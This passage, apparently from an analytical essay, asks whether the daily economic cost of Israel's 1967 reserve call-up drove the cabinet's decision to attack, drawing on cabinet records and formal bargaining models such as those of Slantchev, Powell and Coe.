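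Eshkol could have ignored a small party and a hostile newspaper, but he could not ignore pressure from his own side. On 30 and 31 May, most members at two Mapai meetings demanded that Dayan become defense minister. Haim Moshe Shapira, the interior minister and leader of the National Religious Party, told Eshkol that he spoke for fifty members of the 120-seat Knesset and might have a majority within hours. Eshkol offered the defense ministry to Yigal Allon, the labor minister, but too late. At the cabinet meeting on 31 May, Allon said that leaders should not take direction from an article or an advertisement. The welfare minister, Yosef Burg, said he envied colleagues who could close their eyes and ears to the press. The next day Eshkol gave way and appointed Dayan, and the new government of national unity had the support of 111 members.

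Several of Dayan's leading backers opposed an early attack, so support for his appointment was not necessarily support for war. Ben-Gurion had told Rabin that the call-up was a mistake and that Israel should not go to war at that point. Shimon Peres, Rafi's secretary, wanted the army to dig in. Shapira also opposed attacking, and Eshkol asked him, "You want Dayan and you don't want war?" The wider public may have understood the appointment differently. Friendly described it as "in effect a demand for decision in terms of days" rather than weeks.

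Avnery thought that Dayan met a psychological need. He wrote that soldiers jumped out of their trenches to embrace each other when the radio announced Dayan's appointment. Avnery does not say that he saw this, but he was writing soon after the war. If the soldiers did celebrate, they did so while still mobilized and with no date for going home, so part of what had troubled them must have been doubt about who was in charge. A new minister could ease that doubt without a war or a stand-down.

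### Fear of destruction and weariness with waiting

The dates also make weariness an unlikely main cause of Eshkol's defeat. He gave his speech four days after the large call-up of 24 May, and he lost the defense ministry four days after that. Few reservists or their families can have been exhausted by then, though many were certainly anxious. In the survey of 3 June, 63 percent thought Israel was waiting to see how much help it would get from abroad, so most respondents saw some purpose in the delay.

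Friendly's dispatches do contain evidence of impatience. He often heard people in the street say that a confrontation was inevitable and that it was better for it to come now than later. They may have been tired of waiting, but they may equally have believed that the Arab armies were getting stronger. He also reported a general view that Israel could not keep up the mobilization for more than a few weeks. Israel had not yet reached that limit, though people who expect to run out of time may act before they do.

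Later recollections cannot settle what morale was like, because victory changed how Israelis saw the wait. An ICGS essay contrasting the unity of 1967 with the divisions of 2024 describes a public that trusted its leaders, but the newspapers and jokes of late May 1967 do not match that description. Zeev Schiff, Haaretz's military correspondent, criticized the government's caution at the time but wrote thirty years later that much of what had looked like hesitation was reasonable prudence.

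Releasing half the reservists on 29 May would have returned buses to the roads and fathers to their homes, but it would not have made Egypt withdraw any tanks. A public that already thought Eshkol weak might have seen the release as surrender.

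## What moved the cabinet from waiting to attack

On 28 May half of Eshkol's cabinet wanted to go to war, and a week later nearly all of it did. If the cost of keeping the reserves mobilized helped force that change, we would expect ministers and generals to have discussed that cost during the week.

The evidence on what the ministers said is better now than when Oren wrote his essay, when the government still kept the cabinet minutes secret. The historian Yaacov Lozowick has since described, in Tablet, the 935 pages of transcripts for January to July 1967 from the security cabinet, the committee of ministers that oversees the army. During the crisis the whole cabinet often sat as this committee, because leaks from it carried serious penalties. Lozowick quotes some speeches and paraphrases most of them in a line or two, so his article is a good guide to the main arguments but could easily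 leave out a passing remark about the economy.

### The decision to wait

On 21 May, before Egypt closed the straits, ministers were already talking about war. Yisrael Galili, one of the two leading hawks, asked how the air force could be sure of destroying Egypt's planes before Egypt attacked. Two days later Rabin proposed destroying the planes first and then seizing Gaza and part of Sinai, which Israel could trade for reopening the straits. According to Oren, Rabin warned that waiting could raise Israeli casualties to as many as fifty thousand and would leave Israel unable to deter Nasser. Zalman Aranne, the education minister, and Haim Moshe Shapira, the interior minister, replied that an attack would leave the north open to Syria and that the United States had made no firm commitment to defend Israel.

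The cabinet gave Johnson the 48 hours he had asked for. Eban later told the Americans that Ambassador Barbour had held off a strike that day by mentioning a possible international naval force. In a memorandum to Johnson, reproduced by the Harvard Kennedy School, Rusk wrote that this had given the Israelis hope of an alternative to surrender or war.

By 26 May the ministers' most immediate fear was an attack from the air. During their meeting that day, Rabin came in to report that four Egyptian MiGs had crossed into Israel, some of them heading for the nuclear reactor at Dimona. They flew too high for Israel's missiles, and its fighters had failed to catch them. Eshkol asked why six planes were not circling over the reactor day and night, and the generals said this would wear out the aircraft. This wear was another daily burden of staying ready, and the air force limited it by not flying the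 patrols. The Wilson Center's *Minutes of an Extended Meeting of the Ministerial Committee on Security Issues* (1967), a translated excerpt, includes an editor's note that Ezer Weizman, the chief of operations, feared that some forty bombers would attack Dimona that night.

The same afternoon, Aharon Yariv, the head of military intelligence, told the Israeli Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee that Nasser could gather more strength the longer the crisis lasted. David Hacohen, the committee's chairman, thought any further pause endangered the country's existence. Eshkol said some commanders thought every half day could be crucial. But Eban was about to see Johnson, and Eshkol did not want the Americans to say that Israel had "Pearl Harbored" them by sending an envoy to lull them while it prepared to strike.

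The next day, Israeli officials warned Barbour of an Egyptian air strike. According to Barbour's telegram to the State Department, the director-general of the foreign ministry suggested that a secret visit by an American officer to compare intelligence estimates might calm the army. Such a visit could have eased the fear of an Egyptian strike, but the mobilized reservists would still have been away from their jobs.

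At the cabinet meeting of 28 May, Rabin argued that attacking would be even harder in three weeks. According to a reconstruction by Jack May for BICOM, a British research center on Israel, Eshkol asked whether Rabin was willing to defy Johnson and said he would not listen to him if the answer was yes. Shapira said he had more confidence in American promises than in the army's ability to break the Egyptians. Then a message arrived from Johnson, who warned that the Soviets might intervene and asked Israel not to strike first. Oren believes that this message and one from Moscow persuaded the cabinet to wait.

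Eshkol was probably closer to war that day than his radio address suggested. Avnery counts him among the nine ministers who voted for it. The political scientist Ersun Kurtulus, in *The Notion of a "Pre-emptive War"* (2007), quotes Eshkol as saying after the war that he would have urged the government to fight if he had not heard from Johnson and Rusk. The large call-up was only four days old when the ministers voted. If half the cabinet already wanted to attack, the costs that had built up by then cannot have been their main reason, although these ministers may have been thinking about the costs to come.

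### From the Jordanian pact to the vote for war

King Hussein's pact with Egypt on 30 May changed the military argument. When the generals met the ministers on 2 June, Rabin warned that the longer Israel waited, the more likely Jordan, Iraq and Syria were to join an offensive. Ginsburg's *Revealed, the war before the Six Day War* reports that Rabin described a military and diplomatic noose that nobody else would loosen. Ginsburg dates the meeting to 3 June, but Gluska places it at 9:25 a.m. on Friday 2 June.

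The other generals mostly talked about Egypt. Yeshayahu Gavish, who commanded the southern front, showed the ministers maps of the Egyptian forces as they stood on 22 May, in the previous week and on that day, and said more troops were coming from Yemen. Mordechai Hod, the head of the air force, said his pilots would do their job under any conditions, but that every 24 hours of delay increased the losses Israel might suffer. Yariv saw no military advantage in waiting longer. He also thought the United States would condemn an attack but not seriously obstruct it.

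Eshkol still wanted a few more days, though the army was telling him, section by section, how delay would hurt it on the battlefield. He worried about how Washington would react to a hasty attack. He told the generals that Israel would need to rearm even if it won, and that attacking too early could lose it the sympathy, money and equipment it would need afterward. Money was therefore one of his reasons to wait.

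Meir Amit, the head of Israel's foreign intelligence service, the Mossad, came back from Washington that night believing that the Americans would not object to an attack. But he advised waiting another week and sending an Israeli ship through the straits. Allon objected that sending the ship would alert the Egyptians that an attack was coming. Dayan shouted that waiting was lunacy and that Israelis would lose their country if they let Egypt start the war.

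On 4 June Yariv told the cabinet that Iraqi troops were moving into Jordan, that more Egyptians were arriving in Sinai and that some Egyptian commandos seemed to be preparing to attack. Eban said that American efforts to break the blockade would take at least another week. Those efforts would also do nothing about the Arab armies, which by then worried the ministers more than the blockade did. Haim Gvati, the agriculture minister, said he was surprised that anyone expected the great powers would ever give Israel permission to attack.

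All the ministers agreed that war was inevitable. Yisrael Barzilai and Mordechai Bentov, of the left-wing Mapam party, still wanted to warn the powers that Israel's patience had nearly run out. Shapira, who had opposed war alongside them, now accepted that there was no time left. In Lozowick's account of this final debate, nobody mentions the cost of the call-up.

### Who raised the cost of the call-up

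The table lists the main reasons that ministers, officers and officials gave for acting soon, with the clearest examples of each.

| Reason for acting soon | Who raised it, and when | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt's growing strength in Sinai | Rabin, 23 and 28 May; Yariv and Hacohen, 26 May; Gavish and Hod, 2 June | Oren; May; Israeli Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee; Tablet |
| An Egyptian first strike from the air | Galili, 21 May; Weizman, 26 May; officials speaking to Barbour, 27 May | Tablet; Wilson Center; State Department |
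| Lost deterrence | Rabin, 23 May; Sharon, 28 May and 2 June | Oren; Ginsburg |
| Jordan and Iraq joining Egypt | Rabin, 2 June; Yariv, 4 June | Ginsburg; Tablet |
| Fading hope of an international fleet | Yariv, 2 June; Eban, 4 June | Oren; Tablet |
| The weakening economy | Unnamed, 26 May; Peled, 2 June | Tablet; Ginsburg |

The economy came up on 26 May as one of several reasons the ministers felt trapped. Lozowick writes that most of the reserves were mobilized and that the economy could not afford this for long. He does not say who made the point, and he may be combining several remarks. He lists it after the Egyptian build-up, the signs that Egypt meant to attack and the likelihood that Jordan would join in. The ministers then agreed to wait for Eban and spent the rest of the meeting discussing whether to bring the opposition into the government. The official list of those present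 does not include Sapir, the finance minister.

The only economic remark in the parliamentary committee's record of the same day is Serlin's explanation of why the call-up was incomplete, and he did not use it to argue for war. But the record stops at 6:45 p.m. because a religious member objected to writing on the Sabbath, so members may have said more about the economy afterward.

Peled made the clearest statement by a general on 2 June, when he told the ministers that Israel's endurance was not endless, and that the enemy was growing stronger and the economy weaker. Ginsburg calls him Moshe Peled, but the speech matches one that Lozowick attributes to Matti Peled, the army's quartermaster, who had reason to know what the army had taken from civilian life. Still, the economy was one of several points he listed, and his main complaint was that the government would not explain itself. Eshkol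 addressed his reply to Sharon and did not respond to Peled's point about the economy.

Amit went much further when speaking privately to Americans. A record of his remarks dated 2 June, *Views of General Meir Amit, Head of the Israel Intelligence Service* (1967), became public only in March 2026. Amit said Nasser had made a mistake by closing the straits, because moving his army into Sinai would have been enough "to ruin Israel's economy by forcing Israel to keep its reserves mobilized."

 

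He added that the harvest was still in the fields and that Israel could not send its reservists home while 82,000 Egyptian troops remained in Sinai. He said it was better to die fighting than to starve.

Amit, who advised the prime minister, was stating the claim outright. But he was trying to win American support, and Oren writes that he set out to be as provocative as possible in Washington. Israelis were also nowhere near starving, since most of those surveyed on 3 June thought the shops were well supplied. The best reason to discount his remarks is that within about two days of telling the Americans that the mobilization would ruin Israel, he advised his own government to keep it going for another week.

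Amit also gave the Americans military reasons for haste. He thought that an Egyptian air strike on Dimona or the airfields was very possible, and that Israel's casualties would probably be double what they would have been a week or ten days earlier. Richard Helms, the CIA's director, summarized Amit's main points for Johnson in a covering memorandum (CIA, 1967). He included Amit's prediction that Israel would win in three to four weeks and lose about 4,000 soldiers, but not the economic argument, which appeared only in the attachment.

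That prediction weakens the economic case for attacking. A war of three to four weeks would have kept the reservists away from work for at least as long as the three-week delay Eban had proposed on 28 May. Lozowick reports that the ministers also expected a long and bloody war. An attack could save money only if the alternative was to wait even longer, or to wait and then fight anyway.

Helms had therefore heard the economic argument before the CIA produced its memorandum of 3 June, so the memorandum's omission of the call-up does not mean that Israelis never raised it. Its analysts either had not seen the record of the conversation or did not think the point important enough to include.

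### The release of 30,000 reservists

During the last week of May, Israel sent home 30,000 reservists whom the army considered nonessential, according to Kurtulus. If about 150,000 were mobilized at the time, this was one in five. At the average output of IL 36 per worker per day, their return would have saved the economy about IL 1 million a day.

Israel's Defense Ministry says that some reservists were released for economic reasons. This supports part of the claim, since the government would not have weakened the army during a crisis to relieve a burden it thought trivial. But Amit exaggerated when he told the Americans that Israel could not send its reserves home, since it had just sent some of them home.

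But the army could not have kept releasing people at that rate. It had presumably started with those it needed least, and after 30 May it also had to plan for a war with Jordan. Sending home another 30,000 would probably have meant breaking up units that faced the Egyptians. The release made waiting perhaps a fifth cheaper, enough to help over a few weeks but not to let Israel keep the rest of the army mobilized for a year.

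Kurtulus is unsure whether the release was a way to save money or a trick. He cites Barton Whaley, who studied military deception and thought the release may have led Arab and Soviet intelligence to conclude that Israel was not planning a war. Other steps in the following days were certainly meant to mislead. On 3 June Dayan told reporters that it was too late for a spontaneous military response and too early to judge the results of diplomacy. He later wrote that he had hoped to give the impression that war was not near. After the vote on 4 June, the government announced that its ambassador was returning to Washington to continue diplomatic efforts.

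The release of the 30,000 reservists probably began as a way to save money. It came the same week the cabinet decided to give diplomacy more time, when the army had good reason to reduce the expense of a longer wait. A few days later, it could still have helped to deceive Egypt. Egypt seems to have relaxed. It eased its emergency regulations and travel restrictions, and Israel destroyed 304 of Egypt's 419 warplanes, most of them on the ground. But nothing connects either fact to the release in particular. Egyptian officials had many other reasons to think that war was not imminent, including their vice president's planned visit to Washington on 7 June.

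### Whether the recession was a motive

Some writers have proposed a different economic explanation, that Israel's leaders welcomed war because it would distract the public from the recession. Oren attributes this view to the political economist Michael Shalev, the political scientist Yoav Peled and the sociologist Yagil Levy. Shalev pointed out that high unemployment was unusual for Israel in the middle of two decades of rapid growth. Peled and Levy argued that the conflict with the Arab states did not require the escalation that began in 1964, and that the escalation compensated for the state's retreat from its social principles.

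Oren replies that the tens of thousands of Israeli documents released by the time he wrote contain no reference to a desire to divert attention from the economy. This is limited evidence, because leaders with such a motive would have had good reason not to write it down, and Oren was working mainly from diplomatic files. He also concedes that the theory's supporters imply it more than they state it. In the passage he quotes, Shalev credits the recovery to the government's expansionary policies and does not mention a war.

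The course of the crisis is better evidence against the theory. Egypt moved first, Eshkol resisted calling up the reserves, and the cabinet twice chose to wait when its generals wanted to attack. Sapir, the finance minister dealing with the recession, was among those urging caution. A government looking for a distraction would hardly have waited until the public had turned against it and the prime minister had lost the defense ministry.

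Peled and Levy's argument about the years before the crisis is harder to dismiss, because the decisions of May and June provide little evidence about it. After Israeli planes shot down six Syrian aircraft on 7 April, Barzilai told the security cabinet he could not escape the impression that Israel had provoked the clash. But two days after he said this, Eshkol and Rabin asked to cultivate about 150 acres of disputed land near the Syrian border, and most ministers balked because they feared a wider conflict. Some Israelis may well have been too ready to fight Syria that spring, but the cabinet as a whole was not looking for a war.

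### Whether the attack was preemptive

Kurtulus has a different objection to the usual description of the war as preemptive. He argues that an attack is preemptive only if it comes during an acute crisis with both armies on high alert, both sides have offensive weapons that a first strike could destroy, and the two sides are roughly equal in offensive strength. He accepts that the last condition was met. The Arab states had about 810 warplanes to Israel's 350, but Israel's pilots were better trained and more of its planes were fit to fly.

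He thinks the other conditions were missing. In his view the crisis had eased after 23 May, because diplomacy was under way, Egypt had practically stopped sending troops into Sinai, and its best armored division had taken up defensive positions. He regards the Jordanian pact as little more than a revival of a 1950 treaty among states that still distrusted each other. He argues that Israel's planes were not vulnerable, because Israel had been building concrete shelters for them since the 1956 war.

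Parts of Kurtulus's argument are weaker than the rest. He assumes that Israel had finished the shelters, and he admits that the Egyptian flights over Dimona count against his claim that Israel's airspace was hard to penetrate. Gavish's maps also gave the ministers a very different picture of Sinai from the one Kurtulus describes. That picture could have been wrong, but Kurtulus deliberately sets perceptions aside. He calls a war that starts from a mistaken fear of attack "unintentional" rather than preemptive, so he could be right about the label even if the ministers sincerely expected Egypt to strike.

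Kurtulus's evidence about motives is more relevant here. He notes that the government had considered seizing Gaza as a bargaining chip, which makes little sense if it expected a full-scale attack at any moment. Israeli leaders also spent much of the crisis seeking American approval, and several worried most about the long-term loss of deterrence. Kurtulus concludes that the war was closer to preventive than preemptive. He wrote before the cabinet minutes were available and said a definite answer would require them. Lozowick's account fits his conclusion fairly well, since the ministers agreed on 4 June that war was inevitable, which does not mean they thought Egypt was about to start it.

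The cost of the call-up does not fit neatly under either label, but it could strengthen a preventive motive. If Israel had to send its soldiers home within a few months and Egypt did not, the balance in Sinai would shift toward Egypt even if Nasser sent no reinforcements. Some generals may have had this in mind when they said time was working against Israel. But in their surviving speeches, they talked about Egyptian forces getting stronger and hardly mentioned their own getting weaker.

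### How much the call-up mattered

The cost of the call-up was probably a minor cause of the decision to attack. Ministers knew about it, at least one general raised it with them, and it was high enough that the army released 30,000 people. It helped to rule out waiting indefinitely, but there is little sign that it determined when Israel attacked or changed any minister's vote.

New members can explain much of the cabinet's shift between 28 May and 4 June, even if no one changed his mind. The cabinet had been split nine to nine, and then Dayan and Menachem Begin, the main opposition leader, joined it. Dayan wanted to attack on 5 June. If Begin agreed with him, their two votes would have broken the tie. The strain of the call-up probably played only a small part in bringing Dayan into office.

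Among those who did change their minds, Eban is the best documented. Oren attributes his change to the loss of Israeli deterrence and to messages suggesting that Washington would not blame Israel for acting. Shapira had considered the burden of readiness before. In January, when Rabin described how hard it was to live with constant alert on the Syrian border, Shapira answered that high alert was better than war. By 4 June he had given up on staying on alert instead of going to war, but Lozowick does not suggest that the expense of the alert was the reason.

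Israeli officials also seem to have thought they could wait longer than they did. The cabinet had discussed a delay of three weeks, but Israel attacked after eight days. On 30 May Eban told reporters that Israel would wait for "weeks rather than months," according to a CIA report (1967). A few days later an Israeli diplomat in Washington gave the White House the impression that Eshkol might wait two weeks. Saunders, the White House aide, later warned against reading too much into this (US State Department, *Prewar Crisis, May 15–June 4, 1967*).

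This judgment could change if the full minutes contain a long argument about the economy that Lozowick left out. Ministers may also have said little about the cost because everyone took it for granted. But if the reservists had cost nothing, the Egyptians would still have been digging in, Hussein would still have joined Nasser, and Dayan would still have wanted to attack. If Hussein had stayed out and the convoy had sailed, the cost of the call-up would more likely have led the army to send more reservists home.

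## How a daily cost of readiness changes the choice between attacking and waiting

Ministers hardly discussed the cost of the call-up in 1967, but they could have overlooked a good reason to attack. One way to check is to compare the cost of attacking today with the expected cost of waiting one more day. The comparison needs five quantities:

- *W*, the cost of a war that starts today
- *c*, the daily cost of readiness
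- *p*, the chance that the crisis ends peacefully within the next day
- *S*, the cost of the settlement that ends it, such as leaving the straits closed
- *d*, the other losses from a day's delay, because the enemy grows stronger or may strike first

### A rule for one more day

A government that attacks today pays *W*. If it waits until tomorrow, it pays *c* + *d* for the day. With probability *p* the crisis then ends and it pays *S*. With probability 1 − *p* the crisis continues, and it can still attack at a cost of *W*. The expected cost of waiting is therefore

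*c* + *d* + *pS* + (1 − *p*)*W*

Waiting is better when this sum is less than *W*, which simplifies to

*p*(*W* − *S*) > *c* + *d*

The left side is the government's expected saving from the chance of peace. The right side is the cost of staying ready for one more day to preserve that chance. The rule doesn't depend on anything specific to armies, so it also applies to a government that stands ready to act against a rival AI project.

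The risk that the enemy strikes first is part of *d*. If the enemy has a 1 percent chance of striking first on a given day, and a first strike would make the war cost IL 1 billion more, the risk adds IL 10 million to *d*.

If none of the numbers changes overnight, the comparison comes out the same tomorrow and the government should keep waiting. In a real crisis, they do change. In *Military Threats*, the political scientist Branislav Slantchev describes a leader facing an ultimatum who prefers to wait if the enemy is less than 50 percent likely to attack, and to strike first otherwise. Bad news can push the estimate past 50 percent and change the leader's choice without changing the leader's preferences. Likewise, an Israeli minister who voted to wait on 28 May and to attack on 4 June could have wanted the same things on both days. Between the two votes, Jordan's pact with Egypt raised *d*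 and the failure of the convoy plan lowered *p*.

### The figures for 1967

Full mobilization cost Israel roughly IL 7 million a day in lost output, at the upper end of the estimates based on the Bank of Israel's figures. Sapir put the cost of the war at IL 3 billion. Suppose for now that a settlement costs nothing and delay does no military harm (*S* = *d* = 0). Waiting is then better if *p* is more than 7/3,000, or about 0.23 percent a day. Over the three extra weeks that Eban had proposed, this adds up to a chance of a settlement of just under 5 percent.

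All of these inputs are doubtful, so the table changes them one at a time.

| Assumption | *c* + *d*, IL million | *W* − *S*, IL million | Daily chance of peace needed | Same chance over three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 7 | 3,000 | 0.23% | 5% |
| Army supplies included in *c* | 12 | 3,000 | 0.40% | 8% |
| Army's estimate of twenty million dollars a day | 60 | 3,000 | 2.0% | 35% |
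| War costs only the 1967 rise in security spending | 7 | 776 | 0.90% | 17% |
| Settlement costs half as much as the war | 7 | 1,500 | 0.47% | 9% |
| Delay adds 1 percent of the war's cost each day | 37 | 3,000 | 1.2% | 23% |

On most of these assumptions, money alone was a weak reason to attack, since IL 3 billion would have paid for about fourteen months of full mobilization. But a minister who believed the army's inflated estimate would have needed a one-in-three chance of peace over three weeks to justify waiting, and by June those odds may have seemed too optimistic.

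Sapir's figure also dates from after the war, which was much shorter than Israelis had expected. In May they would probably have put *W* higher, which further weakens the case for attacking to save money.

The calculation leaves out deaths. A war kills far more people than a few weeks of waiting do, so counting deaths raises *W* and favors waiting.

It also leaves out what Israel would lose by giving way over the straits. Some Israelis thought that backing down would only bring a worse war later. For them *S* was at least as large as *W*, so even a high chance of such a settlement was no reason to wait.

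Victory could also bring gains that reduce the net cost of war, such as reopening the straits and destroying the Egyptian army in Sinai. If these were worth IL 2 billion to Israel, *W* would fall to IL 1 billion and the required chance would rise to 0.7 percent a day. The gains would have to offset nearly all of the cost of war before IL 7 million a day made much difference.

The most important omission is *d*. It can be roughly estimated from Amit's forecast of about 4,000 Israeli dead and his forecast that casualties would be double those expected a week or ten days earlier. If deaths had doubled too, the expected toll had been rising by 200 to 290 a day. Counting lives instead of money, waiting another day at that rate was worthwhile only if the chance of peace was above roughly 5 to 7 percent, at least twenty times the threshold based on lost output. Amit had a reason to exaggerate, and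 the toll could not have kept doubling every week, but even a tenth of that increase would have been a stronger reason to hurry than lost output was.

A small daily cost does favor attacking in one situation, when leaders consider war certain. On 4 June the ministers agreed that war was inevitable, which puts *p* near zero. Waiting then only postpones the war, so any positive *c* is a reason to have it sooner. The cost of the call-up was therefore a sound but minor reason not to delay a war the ministers already expected, though it had been a poor reason to give up on diplomacy.

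### Money already spent

By the evening of 4 June the mobilization had cost Israel about IL 74 million in output. The rule does not include this figure, because Israel had lost that output whether it attacked, waited or sent everyone home, and adding the same amount to the cost of each option leaves the comparison unchanged. A minister who argued that Israel had to attack because it had already paid so much would have been making the sunk-cost error. The same error can prolong a wait if a government keeps paying for diplomacy because it does not want its earlier spending to have been wasted.

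No minister or general is on record as making this argument in 1967. When Peled warned that the economy was getting weaker, he was talking about future costs, which do belong in the decision.

The past can still matter as evidence. If two weeks of diplomacy have failed to produce a result, a government has reason to lower its estimate of *p*. Standing down after a large call-up may also embarrass a leader politically, but that is not a sunk cost, because the leader can still avoid it by staying mobilized.

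### Deadlines and standing down

The rule so far assumes that a government can stay mobilized indefinitely, but Israel could not. Suppose it could hold out for exactly 21 more days and would then attack. With a 1 percent daily chance of peace, and *S* and *d* still at zero, the crisis would end peacefully within that time in 19 percent of cases. On average, Israel would pay for 19 days of readiness, or IL 133 million, and save IL 571 million in war costs. Waiting would still be better than attacking on each of the 21 days, because each day of waiting would cost the same and bring the same chance of peace.

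A deadline alone is therefore a reason to attack by the last day, not on the first. It becomes more dangerous if the enemy knows about it. Egypt could then refuse to negotiate and wait for the Israeli army to go home, which would lower *p*. It could also prepare for an attack near the end, which would raise *d*. Van Evera argues in *Causes of War* that states whose position is getting worse often rush their diplomacy and make mistakes that lead to war, or give up on diplomacy because they expect a stronger opponent to break any agreement.

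When time runs out, the government can also stand down. It then stops paying *c*, but the enemy may attack before the reservists return, or keep its gains because it no longer faces a threat. The enemy may also repeat its original move a month later and force another expensive call-up.

A high daily cost makes waiting worse than both attacking and standing down, but the choice between those two depends on whether a war would be worse than the risks and concessions of standing down. The economic argument for war in 1967 therefore works only if Israel could not safely send its soldiers home, which depended on Egypt's army and intentions rather than Israel's economy.

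A partial stand-down is easier to evaluate. The release of 30,000 reservists in late May saved about IL 1 million a day. If a surprise attack on the smaller army would have cost Israel an extra IL 3 billion, the release was worthwhile as long as it raised the daily chance of such an attack by less than one in 3,000. That is a low limit, but the army could stay under it by releasing cooks and clerks before tank crews.

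Fear of looking weak can rule out a stand-down even when the military risk is small. Slantchev doubts that a state should sacrifice much to avoid looking weak, because a reputation for firmness helps only in a later crisis that may never happen, while the sacrifice must be made now. He makes a similar point about preventive war, which Bismarck compared to "suicide from fear of death". Israeli generals could have answered that the next test would come within weeks, with the same Egyptian army still in Sinai.

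### When mobilizing makes war more attractive

Money already spent on mobilization does not affect the choice between attacking and waiting, but the army it paid for does. Slantchev's *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005) starts from this double effect. Earlier theories mostly treated as separate two ways for a state to show that its threat is serious: spending money that only a determined state would spend, and tying its own hands so that backing down becomes worse than fighting. Mobilization does both, since the money is gone whatever happens and the larger army improves the odds of winning.

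In Slantchev's model, one state holds a territory that another state, the challenger, may want. The holder does not know how much the challenger values the territory. It first chooses how large an army to mobilize and pays for it. The challenger sees this army and either drops the matter or pays for an army of its own. The holder can then give up the territory, attack or stand firm. If it stands firm, the challenger attacks or backs down. Each side's chance of winning depends on its share of the mobilized forces.

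In one of his examples, the territory is worth 0.6 to the holder and 0.5 to the challenger, and both know this. War costs the holder 0.2 and the challenger 0.01. Before mobilizing, the holder would rather give up the territory, which yields 0, than fight, which yields −0.02 at best. Once it has spent 0.37 on mobilizing, giving up yields −0.37 and fighting yields about −0.05. The holder now prefers to fight, and the challenger sees this and backs down.

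The holder prefers to fight because its army would probably win. It has lost the 0.37 whether it fights or gives up, and leaving that loss out, fighting is worth 0.32 and giving up is worth nothing. So although the choice can look like the sunk-cost error, the past loss is not the reason for it.

If the holder does not know what the territory is worth to the challenger, it mobilizes only 0.25. Against the same challenger, this is enough to make the holder fight rather than back down afterward, but not enough to deter the challenger. They go to war even though each side knows by then that the other will fight. Across all possible challengers, the chance of war in this example is 19 percent, rising to 30 percent once a challenger has mobilized.

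Challengers who value the territory moderately, between 0.36 and 0.55, go to war. Those who value it less stay out. Those who value it more spend 0.50 on mobilizing, more than they would if they planned to fight, and the holder gives in. A crisis that ends peacefully can therefore involve larger armies than one that ends in war.

Bluffing can also work, which earlier models of credible threats had ruled out. When the challenger's cost of war is 0.35, the holder expects less trouble and mobilizes only 0.07. Any challenger who values the territory at 0.33 or more then mobilizes, and the holder gives way. About 13 percent of these challengers are bluffing and would back down if the holder stood firm, but the other 87 percent would fight, so the holder does better to give way. The holder is thus more likely to give way to an opponent with a high cost of war, because it has prepared less against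 that opponent.

In his book, Slantchev concludes that threats can prevent wars but tend to be expensive, so leaders may decide that fighting is easier than coercion. The Israeli call-up partly fits this argument, since it made an attack possible and reduced the losses Israel could expect from one. That probably pushed Israel toward war more than the lost output did, though Egypt's reinforcements made an attack harder.

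Slantchev's model is a poor guide to the pressure of a long wait, because each side pays for its army once and a further day costs nothing. He also assumes that defenders have an advantage, so the side holding the territory never attacks first. He reports that his main results still hold when attackers have the advantage, which is closer to the air war of 1967. The model also allows no compromise over the territory. Bluffs always succeed in it, and he concedes that this may be only because one side has no secrets. The model's roles are also hard to assign in 1967. Egypt was the challenger when it closed the straits, but a day later it was defending the closure, and Israel had to decide whether to reverse it.

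The political scientist James Fearon argued that the cost of mobilization rarely seems to be leaders' main concern in a crisis. Slantchev replies that this objection overlooks how mobilization changes the likely outcome of a war. The Israeli cabinet's discussions are consistent with both views, since ministers heard a great deal about the military balance and little about money.

### When peace costs more than war

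Many theories of war start from the puzzle of why states fight at all. War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so there should be a deal that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, first printed in 1995, Fearon (2009) argued that such deals exist under very broad conditions. Later theories mostly explained why states fail to reach them, either because they hide information or because they cannot trust each other to keep a bargain.

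Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, pointed out that these theories usually treat war as expensive but deterrence as free. In his model, two states divide their resources between weapons and consumption in every period. A state that attacks and wins takes what is left of the other's resources and no longer has to spend on deterrence. If both states care a great deal about the future, at least one prefers to attack when the share of resources war would destroy is smaller than the sum of the share they spend on arms and an allowance for the attacker's advantage. For example, if war would permanently destroy 10 percent of their combined resources and arming takes 12 percent in every period, peace breaks down even if the attacker has no advantage.

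Powell illustrates his argument with a letter that President Eisenhower wrote in 1953 about deterring the Soviet Union. Eisenhower feared that paying indefinitely for a force ready to retaliate at any moment "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". The United States paid for decades without going to war with the Soviet Union or becoming a dictatorship. Eisenhower saw the temptation that Powell describes, but it was not strong enough to produce an attack, perhaps because the damage a nuclear war would cause grew even faster than the cost of deterrence.

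Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, a Harvard dissertation, extends the argument to other kinds of expensive peace and applies it to actual wars. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100. Staying at peace will cost them 30 in arms in total, and a war would cost them 20. If each has an even chance of winning the 80 left after a war, each expects to get 40 from fighting. A peaceful deal would have to give each of them at least 40, but peace leaves only 70 to share. At least one of them will prefer war, even if neither has any secrets or is getting stronger.

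Coe's main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. In his model, the United States can pay in every period to contain Iraq through sanctions, inspections and the threat of force. Containment keeps the chance of an Iraqi nuclear weapon low, but the United States has to keep paying for it, while a war would probably end that need. Coe argues that war came when American leaders began to see containment as more expensive than fighting.

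Both countries would have been better off if they had stopped paying these costs. Coe argues that the reasons states cannot avoid war also keep them from cheaper forms of peace. Iraq could not credibly promise not to pursue weapons once containment ended. Israel and Egypt had a milder version of this problem. A mutual pullback from Sinai would have saved both money, but Egypt could have sent its divisions back in.

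Coe concludes that some wars leave the two sides better off on average than the peace they would otherwise have. Outsiders who impose sanctions to make such a war more expensive may prevent it but leave both sides worse off, because they keep paying for the standoff.

Coe's account of Iraq depends on two doubtful assumptions. He assumes that containment could keep Iraq's chance of getting nuclear weapons low for as long as it continued. He notes that even strong advocates of war believed this, but anyone who thinks fear of a future Iraqi bomb drove the decision will prefer an explanation based on a growing threat. He also assumes that war would end the problem immediately. American troops stayed in Iraq until the end of 2011, so leaders who invaded to escape an endless expense misjudged how much war would save them. Coe's argument can explain such a decision without justifying it, because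 it depends on the costs leaders expected.

For Israel, the argument works only over a long period. A year of full mobilization would have cost about IL 2.6 billion, a fifth of national product, and within fourteen months the total would have exceeded Sapir's estimate for the war. War would therefore have been cheaper than keeping the whole army mobilized for years, but Israel had been waiting for only three weeks and could still send some people home. The war also did not end the expense of readiness. Coe counts any burden that remains after the fighting as part of the cost of war, which raises *W* and makes war less attractive as a way to save money.

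### Growing enemies and first strikes

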